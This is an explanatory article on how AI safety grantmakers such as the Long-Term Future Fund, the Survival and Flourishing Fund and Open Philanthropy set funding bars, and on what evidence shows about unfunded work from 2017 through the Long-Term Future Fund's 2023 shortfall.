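# How much AI safety work goes unfunded: the evidence and grantmakers' funding bars

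## How small AI safety grants are decided, and what "unfunded" can mean

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, either because a system pursues something its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. People in the field study what happens inside trained models, test them for dangerous abilities, draft regulation and train newcomers. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work, but much of the rest depends on gifts. Coefficient Giving (2025), the field's largest funder, gave the standard explanation. A company at the frontier benefits quickly from a more capable system, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people, so competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. Small projects are in an even worse position, because an independent researcher who wants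 six months to check whether a safety technique works has nothing to sell.

Since 2023, people who fund or run small AI safety projects have said that good work goes unfunded. Whether they are right, and how much work is affected, depends on how grantmakers decide and what "unfunded" means.

### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest last updated in November 2026, profiles thirteen funders. Five names, some of them older than the present organisations, keep coming up in the evidence about unfunded work:

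- Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* has no staff of its own.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. It began at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.
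- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, chiefly with the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.
- Manifund, founded in 2023, runs a website where applicants post proposals in public and donors fund them directly or through people they trust.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, ran a round named Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and opened a larger platform, Lightcone Commons, in 2026.

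### From application to decision

A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning might ask the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for $50,000 to live on while testing a new way of interpreting language models. As the LTFF described its process in 2023, it assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed the benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold.

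If four managers score this researcher's application 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, the average is 2.75. The LTFF would have funded it in the spring of 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but not after July, when the threshold was 2.9.

The steps after scoring rarely change the outcome. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a spin-off of the LTFF, uses nearly the same method. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, other reviewers then check approved applications for matters such as charity law, almost all pass, and the applicants sign the paperwork.

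These scores are rougher than they look. LTFF managers mostly tried to decide whether an application would clear the threshold, so they did not score the clear cases carefully, and the difference between 0.5 and 1.5 may mean very little. The score also rates the applicant along with the idea. A good project proposed by an unsuitable applicant gets a low score, and readers can't tell from the score whether the project or the applicant was the problem.

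### How a funding bar arises

A funding bar is the lowest rated quality at which a grantmaker will still fund a project. A grantmaker can announce one, as the LTFF did, but the money and the applications determine where it can sit. Take ten invented projects, ranked by average score:

| Project | Score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 3.8 | $120,000 | $160,000 |
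| C | 3.5 | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| D | 3.2 | $110,000 | $300,000 |
| E | 3.0 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| F | 2.8 | $90,000 | $440,000 |
| G | 2.6 | $60,000 | $500,000 |
| H | 2.4 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| I | 2.1 | $70,000 | $670,000 |
| J | 1.6 | $130,000 | $800,000 |

With $600,000, the grantmaker can fund projects A through H, and the bar is 2.4. With half that budget, the money runs out after D and the bar rises to 3.2. E, F, G and H get nothing, although they are no worse than before. The acceptance rate (the share of applications funded) falls from 80% to 40%, and the share of requested dollars funded falls from 75% to 37.5%. These two figures are close here because large and small projects are mixed through the ranking. They can be far apart when the expensive projects score badly, so it matters which one a funder quotes.

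The bar can also rise while the budget stays put. Keep the $600,000 and let two more applicants turn up, one scoring 3.9 and asking for $150,000, the other scoring 3.3 and asking for $100,000. The money now runs out after E, and the bar goes from 2.4 to 3.0. So a funder's announcement that it has raised its bar is not by itself evidence that it has less money. It may have better applicants. (The LTFF reported in 2023 that both things had happened to it at once.)

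The LTFF did this calculation with six months of real applications. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, ranked them by average score, added up the costs from the top, and grouped the applications by the budget at which each would be funded. The fund then published fictional grants modelled on each group, so that donors could see what an extra dollar would fund rather than what the average dollar had funded. The grant a funder would make next, or drop first, is called the marginal grant.

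Most grantmakers also have a floor, a quality below which they would rather keep the money. The Long-Term Future Fund said it would refuse projects it expected to do net harm, whatever its budget. It also said that with $10 million for six months, which would have meant the lowest bar in its history, it might look for better projects itself or start saving. Suppose the floor in the example is 2.0. On a budget of $300,000, unmet requests total $500,000. But J falls below the floor, so more money would have funded only E to I, which cost $370,000. Subtracting grants from requests therefore overstates the funding gap by including J.

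A large funder with ample reserves also has a funding bar. The LTFF tried to spend what it received within months, while Open Philanthropy tried to make the best grants it could over decades, which means comparing this year's applicants with those it expects later. It can therefore turn down a decent project while it still has billions to spend. Coefficient Giving also says that where results are hard to measure, as with global catastrophic risk, it compares grants qualitatively and ranks them against one another, so there may be no published number for the bar.

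### Several evaluators, one bill

Averaging is not the only way to combine opinions. SFF uses what it calls the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", in which several evaluators each state how much good every further dollar would do at each project, and software divides the money accordingly. Suppose Ana and Ben are evaluators with $100,000 each to direct, and four projects apply. To keep the arithmetic short, let each dollar a project can use be worth as much as the last:

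| Project | Can use | Ana's value per dollar | Ben's value per dollar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | $80,000 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Survey | $50,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Podcast | $100,000 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Laboratory | $100,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The software lets them take turns giving a small sum to whichever project they value most among those that can still use money. Both start with the course, and each has given it $40,000 by the time it is fully funded. Ana then gives her remaining $60,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives his to the podcast. Each thinks the other's choice is worthless. The survey gets nothing, although ranking the projects by average score would have put it second and the laboratory last.

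That is by design. SFF (2024), announcing that year's grants, wrote that the system generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. One grant, $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute, is marked with two asterisks because two evaluators publicly disowned it. SFF tempered the rule that year by adding a simulated evaluator based on the average of all the evaluators' opinions, which would have favoured the survey. This simulated evaluator accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended.

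Real evaluators enter downward-sloping curves, because a project's tenth $10,000 usually buys less than its first. The funder also enters curves, which set how far to defer to each evaluator, so Ana and Ben would not know in advance how much money they were directing. When several funders take part, as on Lightcone Commons, they split a project's cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to *Closing the LTFF*, the 2026 post in which the LTFF's managers explained where its last money would go.

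Rounds like this take months. SFF offers speculation grants to applicants who cannot wait, and these grants also qualify them for the next full round. About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, have budgets for these grants, typically $400,000. Each can in principle approve a grant alone within a week. SFF then deducts the grant from whatever the round recommends. An organisation that has received $50,000 gets another $70,000 if the round recommends $120,000, and keeps its $50,000 if the round recommends $30,000. The two amounts can differ widely. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University had a speculation grant of $480,000 when the round recommended $32,000.

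SFF adjusts Speculators' budgets after the round by how highly its evaluators rate their grants, so Speculators have a reason to predict what the evaluators will favor. In SFF's worked example, a Speculator who starts with $200,000 and makes one well-received $50,000 grant ends with $249,000. Speculation grants are therefore less independent of the evaluators' judgments than they might seem. Manifund's digest cites SFF's figure that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so an application that none of the 40 Speculators funds will usually not get a full evaluation.

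Regranting involves no committee. A regrantor makes grants on their own judgement from a budget provided by another donor, and on Manifund regrantors can pay out within days. Each regrantor has their own bar, and a proposal needs to clear only one.

These funders' totals overlap. SFF's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants that Lightspeed Grants organised, so adding the two announced totals counts that money twice.

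### Four situations that people call "unfunded"

People call AI safety work "unfunded" when a grantmaker judged it good but had no money left, when a grantmaker judged it not good enough, when nobody evaluated it properly, or when nobody proposed it. More money would immediately fix the first problem but do little or nothing directly for the others. The evidence for each also differs.

To show that good projects went unfunded because the money ran out, a funder has to publish what it would have funded with more. SFF (2025) did this after a round that distributed $34.92 million. It reran its allocation software with $5 million and then $15 million added, and listed who would have gained. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have received a further $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $1.21 million in the larger. This is about the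 most direct evidence of a shortage a funder can give, though the last $10 million of the larger scenario is extrapolated from the funder's existing preferences, and the exercise doesn't show whether another donor later made up the difference. Lists of near misses, meaning applications that scored just below the bar, are weaker evidence of the same kind. The Long-Term Future Fund published one with the details fictionalised.

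Outsiders have more trouble telling when a funder judged a project not good enough, because the rejection letter is the same whether the project stood at E or at J. A score well below any bar the funder has used, or a written reason, helps. Rejections by several funders who each looked at the project would also be some evidence, but these were rare in 2023. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything* (2023), a question thread run by the LTFF manager Linch Zhang, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

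The same grantmaker warned against treating Open Philanthropy's silence as a verdict, because staff were extremely short of time and only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Response times, evaluators' own accounts, and the number of applications per evaluator hour can reveal this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that SFF's evaluators that year had more than 200 applications to review after those without an initial endorsement had dropped out. They were expected to spend 30 hours on the job, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz, who has served in four SFF rounds, spent more than 30 hours and still found that no one could keep track of so many.

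A delayed decision can also result from a shortage of money. In September 2023 the LTFF was holding applications that met its old funding bar but not its new one while it waited for donations, and applicants could not distinguish this from slow evaluation.

A round's acceptance rate doesn't separate these cases. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications (under 6%). Reviewers had endorsed 91 and screened out 143. If all 33 winners were among the 91, then 58 endorsed projects went unfunded, along with 347 that were neither endorsed nor screened out. The 58 are the best candidates for good work that lacked money. The counts don't show what reviewers thought of the 347, or whether they had time to consider them carefully.

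Work that nobody has proposed can't be counted from applications. The closest thing to a record is a funder's list of projects it wants someone to start. Coefficient Giving published one in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, keeps a similar list, though so far every project on it is in biosecurity. Each list reflects one funder's preferences, and an unclaimed project is a sign of a shortage of people or organisations rather than money. But a lack of money can also keep projects from being proposed, because someone who hears that a fund accepts very few applicants may never apply. Those projects will then look like ones nobody thought of.

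## 2017 to 2022: from few applicants to the collapse of FTX

After the LTFF opened in February 2017, it took in money faster than it spent it. Its only manager, Nick Beckstead, worked mainly for Open Philanthropy, which had a far larger budget and could usually pay for the projects he liked. In its first year the LTFF made one grant, of about $14,000, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. By the summer of 2018 the LTFF had more than $1 million unspent.

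People with small projects could not get this money. Beckstead explained in April 2018 that he had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from one or two people. He didn't want to fund them unvetted, because a weak project can linger and keep a better one from starting. He sent such applicants to two other programmes, one of which was not taking applications at the time. He expected that once those programmes matured, most apparent funding gaps would come from disagreement with the grantmakers' taste rather than a lack of money. Applicants whose proposals he had no time to read that year went unfunded, but a bigger budget would not have helped them.

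*July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018) lists the four LTFF grants that finally used up the money, in what is called a payout report, a fund's public account of its grants over a period. Beckstead gave $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical work on AI safety, $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality, $162,537 to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. All four were established organisations. MIRI (2018) announced its LTFF grant, which was mainly for organisational improvements, together with a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. Another such investor had given it $1.01 million the year before.

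### Too little time, then too little money

A team of five took over from Beckstead that autumn. Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018), in *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions*, reported that they gave away $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available. They had rushed the round to finish before the end-of-year season, when many people donate, and had no time to evaluate many applications that looked promising. Among more than 50 submissions from smaller projects, they saw about $250,000 worth that they would have liked to fund. That is about twice what the fund held, so with a few more weeks to read applications they would probably have run out of money.

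The managers estimated that they could comfortably give away about $2 million a year, including about $800,000 for smaller projects. A commenter thought that small, new projects were already short by more than $1 million, and that two slogans hid the shortage: that the field lacked talent, and that Open Philanthropy's money had solved the funding problem. The commenter considered both roughly true of large, proven organisations, which could grow only as fast as they could hire, but thought that small and unproven projects lacked money, advisers and people whom funders trusted to vouch for them. One of the managers basically agreed, but would have wanted other groups to start making grants, or the fund to change its structure, before the fund gave small projects more than about $1 million a year.

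The fund's best-known remark about people being scarcer than money dates from the same round and concerned Ought, a non-profit that tried to put ideas from alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) into practice. The managers gave Ought only $10,000 because they understood that hiring was holding it back more than funding. They repeated the remark the following spring, when EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) recorded a further $50,000 for Ought. An additional reason for the second grant was that Ought got almost all its money from two sources and wanted more. The remark describes one organisation with two committed backers, so it is little evidence of whether the rest of the field had enough money.

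A single donation also made a large difference to the April 2019 round. After applications had closed, the fund unexpectedly received about $715,000 and reopened them for two weeks. It paid out $875,150, about nine times the November total. Money still wasn't the only limit on grants. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked for $150,000 but got only part of it because the manager who recommended the grant worried that nobody was working on the project full-time.

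EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) describes the next round, which was smaller, with 13 grants totaling $415,697. Some applicants whom the managers had recommended found money elsewhere or changed their plans before the fund paid them. These cases are rare direct evidence of what would have happened to a project without its grant. If the LTFF had rejected the applicants who found money elsewhere, their projects would have looked like good ones that went unfunded.

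### What leaders of organisations thought was scarce

Many in effective altruism at the time thought that people were scarcer than money. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) had argued that the causes the movement considered most pressing already lacked people more than money. The charity then began asking organisations about this.

The first attempt, in August 2016, covered 16 organisations and is reported in 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). Each organisation rated itself from 1 (mostly limited by talent) to 5 (mostly limited by funding), and the average was 2.1. But their managers spent 12% of their time raising money and 9% hiring, which is odd if hiring was the bigger problem. 80,000 Hours suggested that the organisations might not be putting enough effort into hiring, or might think that the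 right candidates did not exist.

From 2017 the survey asked about people and money separately, on scales from 0 to 4. It also asked leaders how much money, received today, would exactly make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable for three years. The figures below come from 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

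| | August 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 38 | 37 |
| Limited by talent (average, 0–4) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Limited by funding (average, 0–4) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Price of losing a senior hire for three years (median) | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Price of losing a junior hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $450,000 |

80,000 Hours came to distrust these prices, which look like strong evidence that people were scarce. In 2019 it added a warning that the wording limited their relevance to most decisions. Leaders were valuing someone they had already found, vetted and trained, and the next applicant would be worth less. Leaders also didn't have to consider what else donors could have done with the money.

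Answers to another question in the 2017 survey were more moderate. Eighteen leaders estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and if it had twice as many applicants of the same quality. On average, they estimated 36% more with double the funding and 48% more with double the applicants. They thought applicants mattered more, but they also expected to make good use of extra money.

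The 2017 respondents explained why their organisations hadn't used spare money to raise salaries until they found the people they needed. One guessed that paying 50% more might improve hiring by 10% but would raise total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need the same raise. Another thought that qualified people "just don't really exist". Others mentioned university pay rules, or thought the harder problem was learning to trust and train newcomers.

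The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours ran the survey again in July 2019, and 33 of the 56 people they invited answered. This time the ends of the scale were defined. For funding, 1 meant that cost was never a practical limit, and 5 meant that the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. For talent, 1 meant that it could hire many outstanding candidates, and 5 meant that it either couldn't get any of the people it needed to grow or was losing good staff. The answers changed very little from 2018. In written comments, leaders most often complained that they had too little capacity to manage and train new staff. At least two worried that AI work was getting too much money.

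This is all weak evidence about small AI safety projects. The 2017 and 2018 surveys sought out organisations that had full-time staff, so someone who wanted six months' salary to work alone would almost never have been asked. Only five of the 37 people who answered in 2018 worked at organisations devoted mainly to AI, and two of those were at the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Another four worked for a funder, Open Philanthropy. The 2019 organisers expected newer and smaller organisations to answer differently. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had already calculated that donors were giving only just enough to cover large existing charities, which might leave little for new ones.

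### Four times the applications

Asya Bergal joined the LTFF as a manager in June 2020 and became its chair in February 2021. According to her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal 2023), the fund then replaced its three rounds a year with rolling applications and stopped requiring grantees to let it publish their grants. She thought both changes brought in good projects that other funders would not have seen.

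EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) put the LTFF's likely spending for the year at $3–8 million, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and mentioned a "funding gap" that the fund hoped to fill partly with $1–1.5 million from SFF. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), in *July 2021*, recorded only $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. The LTFF was therefore reporting a gap when leaders in the movement were more used to hearing that money was plentiful. This gap was the difference between what the fund had and what it hoped to give away, and nobody had yet published a list of good projects that it had turned down for lack of money.

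Applications averaged about 18 a month in 2020, 35 in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. Bergal gave totals for two periods:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Acceptance rate | 16% | 30% |
| Money granted per application received | about $6,200 | about $10,400 |
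| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled even though applications quadrupled, because the fund had about two-thirds more to give for each application and gave slightly smaller grants. Its money had grown sevenfold.

Bergal didn't say why the managers found so many more applications worth funding, but her account suggests that rolling applications and optional publicity improved the pool as well as enlarging it. The fund had also begun making many more grants for upskilling, which pay someone to study for a few months before starting research. Those are cheap and may be easier to approve than a new organisation. A fund with more money can also set a lower bar. The LTFF's bar was lower for most of the year to March 2023 than it was afterwards, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

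The number of people reviewing applications had not grown to match. Managers worked on the fund for roughly three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds, its parent, had one full-time employee. Most applications got one manager's evaluation and a second look from Bergal. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer, but the average over the fund's history was 54 days because some applicants waited a very long time. Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Hiring was hard because the best candidates wanted to concentrate on their own research, and when she hired people she thought weaker, checking their work took her more time than hiring them saved.

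A former manager added that this shortage of time affected who got money, because busy managers relied on their own networks and other people's impressions. This gave applicants they already knew of a much better chance and put ambitious new organisations, which take longest to evaluate, at a disadvantage. If that is right, some of the 615 applications that the LTFF did not fund in the year to March 2023 failed because nobody had time to find out whether they were good.

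Donors could see less of this than before. To save time for evaluation, the LTFF had stopped requiring detailed payout reports and relied on a public database of grants instead. About 11% of the money it recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it did not report publicly.

### The FTX Future Fund

By 2022 the LTFF was no longer the obvious funder for unusual ideas. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million that year on improving humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was one of its main areas of interest. Beckstead, who had once lacked the time to read small proposals for the LTFF, became the Future Fund's chief executive.

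The new fund held an open call that spring and received about 1,700 applications, eight times as many as the LTFF received in all of 2020. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only 69 came from the open call, about 4% of the applications. The rest came from staff initiatives and regrantors.

The Future Fund was trying hard to spend money but had accepted only 4% of its applicants, while the much poorer LTFF was accepting around 30%. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a funder is short of money. It can mean that a well-publicised call attracted many projects that had little to do with the funder's aims, or that the funder prefers to find its grants in other ways. The Future Fund kept the unsuccessful applications private, so outsiders could not tell how good they were.

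In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because of those promises. Others had received their money but did not know whether FTX's creditors could demand it back.

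The collapse of FTX had not made these projects any worse, and the well-resourced Future Fund had already approved them. They were therefore much clearer cases of good work without money than ordinary rejected applications, at least if one trusted the Future Fund's judgement. Many of their leaders turned to the remaining funders.

Within days, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, announced that it was pausing most new commitments to work on the long-term future, including AI safety, for what he hoped would be about a month. He also expected it to raise its funding bar. With the Future Fund gone, Open Philanthropy would have more projects to choose from, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them and might give less to those it supported. It invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply. In early 2023 it ended the pause and adopted a higher bar.

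The collapse brought the LTFF more applications, and Bergal found each decision harder because rejected applicants now had fewer other places to go. It also took up grantmakers' time, with at least one manager busy dealing with the aftermath. Bergal thought the fund became much less reliable over the next eight months, and she changed its application form to warn people with deadlines to apply elsewhere as well.

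### How far the LTFF raised its bar

The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022, from an average score of 2.0 to 2.5. It said it did so because funding had fallen across the whole field. Its own grants rose to about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, from an average of roughly $700,000 a month over the year to March. The Future Fund's applicants now had to look elsewhere, so the LTFF could be more selective and still spend more.

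The managers also estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, by number rather than by dollar value, would have fallen below the new bar. This is the first published estimate of how a rise in the bar affected projects that a funder had already judged worth funding.

The managers made this conditional on their ratings being consistent, so that a 2.3 given in March 2022 meant the same quality as a 2.3 given in December. The ratings may not have been consistent, because managers came and went during the year and each application had one main evaluator, so a generous or strict newcomer could shift a score by several tenths. Shifts of that size matter because the 28% of grants in question all lay within half a point of each other.

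The 28% figure could be too high or too low. A manager who wanted to fund a project in March 2022 might have scored it 2.2, knowing that 2.0 was enough, but given it 2.6 under the new bar. The project would then still have been funded, and 28% overstates the new bar's effect. But if the shortage made managers more critical, a project that scored 2.6 in the spring might have scored 2.4 by winter. The new bar would then have excluded some grants whose original scores cleared it, and 28% is too low. Managers could test this by rescoring a sample of old applications without seeing the original scores.

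## 2023: the Long-Term Future Fund says it is short of money

Even after raising its bar, the LTFF spent more than donors were giving. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870 left, enough for about four weeks at that rate. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) disclosed both figures in the payout report *April 2023*, which covers January 2022 to April 2023, and asked donors for at least $10 million for the coming year. They put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar on hold until they knew how much money would arrive.

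These grants are some of the clearest evidence from that year, because the managers had already read the applications and judged them worth funding but lacked the money. The hold seems to be part of the same decision as raising the threshold to 2.9 that July, since the applications on hold in September fell between the old threshold and the new one. But the managers did not say how many applications were on hold or how much they would cost to fund. Bergal expected to make "several" of the grants after the fundraising, which suggests she did not expect to make them all.

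The first rise in the bar would have excluded 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022. If the second rise excluded 40% of the rest, about 43% of those 2022 grants would have cleared the August 2023 bar. This assumes the two years' applications were alike, but they probably weren't, because the managers thought the 2023 applications were better.

### How the reserves ran down

EA Funds blamed the fall in donations partly on the FTX collapse, which had left other organisations looking for money too, and partly on a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrency. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023; the Effective Altruism Forum usernames of Zhang and Parikh) puts donations to the LTFF in 2022 at $7.4 million. The managers' figures for grants that year range from about $10 million to $12 million, so the fund had used up at least $2.5 million of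 savings before the shortage became public.

By the summer of 2023, individuals were giving the fund about $100,000 to $120,000 a month, roughly a tenth of its spending. The fund had not been trying very hard to raise more. Parikh had spent relatively little time looking after donors, preferring to find good applicants and improve the grantmaking. The managers had not offered to talk to their largest donors until shortly before the appeal.

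The shortage changed how the managers saw grants they had already made. In early 2022, Zhang had recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. Zhang was still broadly glad of the grant in June 2023, but noted that the same sum was arguably much more costly a year later. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also ran Lightcone Infrastructure, wondered in Bergal and colleagues' payout report whether the fund should pay people less. He usually set stipends about 30% below industry pay, then added something for the costs of self-employment. Much lower stipends would drive away some talented applicants but let the fund support more projects with the same money.

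The amounts were large relative to the fund's reserves. Habryka had approved $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, who works on AI alignment, and the fund had not yet paid it when the report came out. That grant would have used more than a fifth of the money the fund had on 3 July. The fund's later estimates of its shortfall are all based on its usual stipends.

### Open Philanthropy replaces its grants with a match

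Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of the LTFF's money in 2022 and had recently paid all of EA Funds' running costs. At about the time of the payout report, EA Funds announced that the fixed grants would stop. For the next six months, Open Philanthropy would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million each for the LTFF and its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. It would not match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year or seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Claire Zabel, who ran the relevant programme at Open Philanthropy, explained that matching them might make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors.

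The announced reason for the change was independence from Open Philanthropy. Bergal chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, and the chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund also worked there. Zabel supervised them both, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Parikh. Some LTFF managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. After the Future Fund collapsed, both sides wanted a visibly separate second funder, partly so that people with small projects could disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their income. The chairs of both funds agreed to step down.

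Parikh expected this to force EA Funds to spend much more time raising money, and probably to reject promising applications that were above other funders' bars. Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded to cover the LTFF's budget for another year, so the fund's shortage came partly from a decision about who should control the money.

A commenter on the appeal suggested that the match might be a polite last grant, because Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar and the LTFF perhaps no longer met it. Zabel's statement doesn't settle the question. She wrote that people should not necessarily read the match as a strong endorsement, and that Open Philanthropy was trying to conserve its support for the projects that seemed best to it. She also said that Open Philanthropy's past experience of the funds had been good, and that they had often supported valuable projects it had not come across.

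For the field as a whole, the match may not have been new money. Zabel expected that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent it on other grantmaking to improve the long-term future. Zhang calculated what this meant for a donor who thinks a dollar does 90% as much good at Open Philanthropy as at the LTFF. Moving $2 from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF then adds only 20 cents of good, so a $1 donation does $1.20 of good instead of the $3 it would do if the match were new money. If the donor thinks a dollar does only 10% as much good at Open Philanthropy, the total is $2.80. So for anyone who rates the two funders about equally, filling the LTFF's gap with matched donations would mostly have moved the gap elsewhere.

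### What each level of funding would have bought

That August, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants that illustrate what donations would have paid for. Each row below lists projects the fund would add if it raised that row's amount over six months.

| Money for six months | Threshold | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
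| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting models ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a series of essays on AI ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD to try a new research area after an earlier grant for retraining produced little ($85,000); a project management workshop ($10,000) |
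| $10 million | below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI ($75,000); travel for a student to present a paper that the managers do not find particularly useful ($2,000) |

Lowering the bar from 2.5 to its 2022 level of 2.0 would have cost about $2.5 million more every six months, a 50% increase. That averages $500,000 for each tenth of a point, so a small shift in scores across all applications could create or remove a large part of a funding gap. The 2.9 bar lay somewhere between the $1 million and $5 million funding levels.

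The LTFF had never spent $7.5 million on grants in six months under its old bar of 2.0. In the year to March 2023, when the bar was 2.0 for most of the time, it gave out about $4.5 million per half-year. Applications had since become better and more numerous, so even if donations had held steady, the fund would have had to raise its bar or find more money.

Zhang described the applicants most affected by these changes as students near the end of a degree at a leading university, or recent graduates, who wanted stipends for independent research. They had shown interest in the field and above-average but not exceptional ability. The LTFF's managers did not find their research proposals compelling, though a mentor might be excited about them. Zhang thought that the median application from this group scored a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so the fund would typically have paid for it in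 the summer of 2022 and turned it down a year later. How much was lost by rejecting these applications depends on how often such grants turn out well. The LTFF was working with outside evaluators to assess its past grants but had no results to publish yet.

Zhang and Parikh warned that the combined ranking probably didn't represent any one manager's views very well. They called the lowest budget, $100,000, unrealistic because many of the managers would quit if the fund had so little to give away. They also assumed that applications would get no better if the fund had more money, an assumption they considered conservative. Managers score carefully only near the threshold, so the order of projects is least reliable at the top and bottom of the table.

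A reader pointed out that Zhang and Parikh had picked applications at random, regardless of size, although the LTFF's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. With only a few examples per level, the sample could easily miss the large grants that used most of the money. The fund accepted the point in its reply.

Managers also disagreed about what low scores meant. A score of zero is supposed to mean that a grant would do as much good as burning the money. One manager who weakly suspected a project of doing slight harm would usually still give it a low positive score, so that keener colleagues could outvote the suspicion. Another would give it a negative score and offer to withdraw the score if others felt strongly. Suppose that two managers score a project 3.5 and a third thinks it slightly harmful. The average is 2.7 if the third manager gives it 1, and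 2.0 if the third gives it −1. Only two or three managers scored each application, so one person's habits could move a project across the whole range between the $7.5 million and $5 million levels.

### The $4.1 million shortfall

On 29 August Linch and calebp published the fund's appeal, which calculated the gap as follows:

1. The LTFF would ideally give out $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months.
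2. Its fair share of EA Funds' running costs was $200,000, which made $6.2 million.
3. At recent rates, individuals would give about $700,000 over the period, and Open Philanthropy would add $1.4 million, for a total of $2.1 million.
4. That left $4.1 million missing.

Because the match was capped, donors would have to supply about half of this gap. The next $1.05 million in donations would bring $2.1 million from Open Philanthropy and exhaust the match, leaving $950,000 for donors to cover alone. Zhang and Parikh asked the public for $2.7 million, which included $700,000 in donations they already expected. An earlier calculation by EA Funds had put the gap at $3.84 million and the extra donations needed at only $1.27 million, but that would have required about $4 million from Open Philanthropy, more than it had offered.

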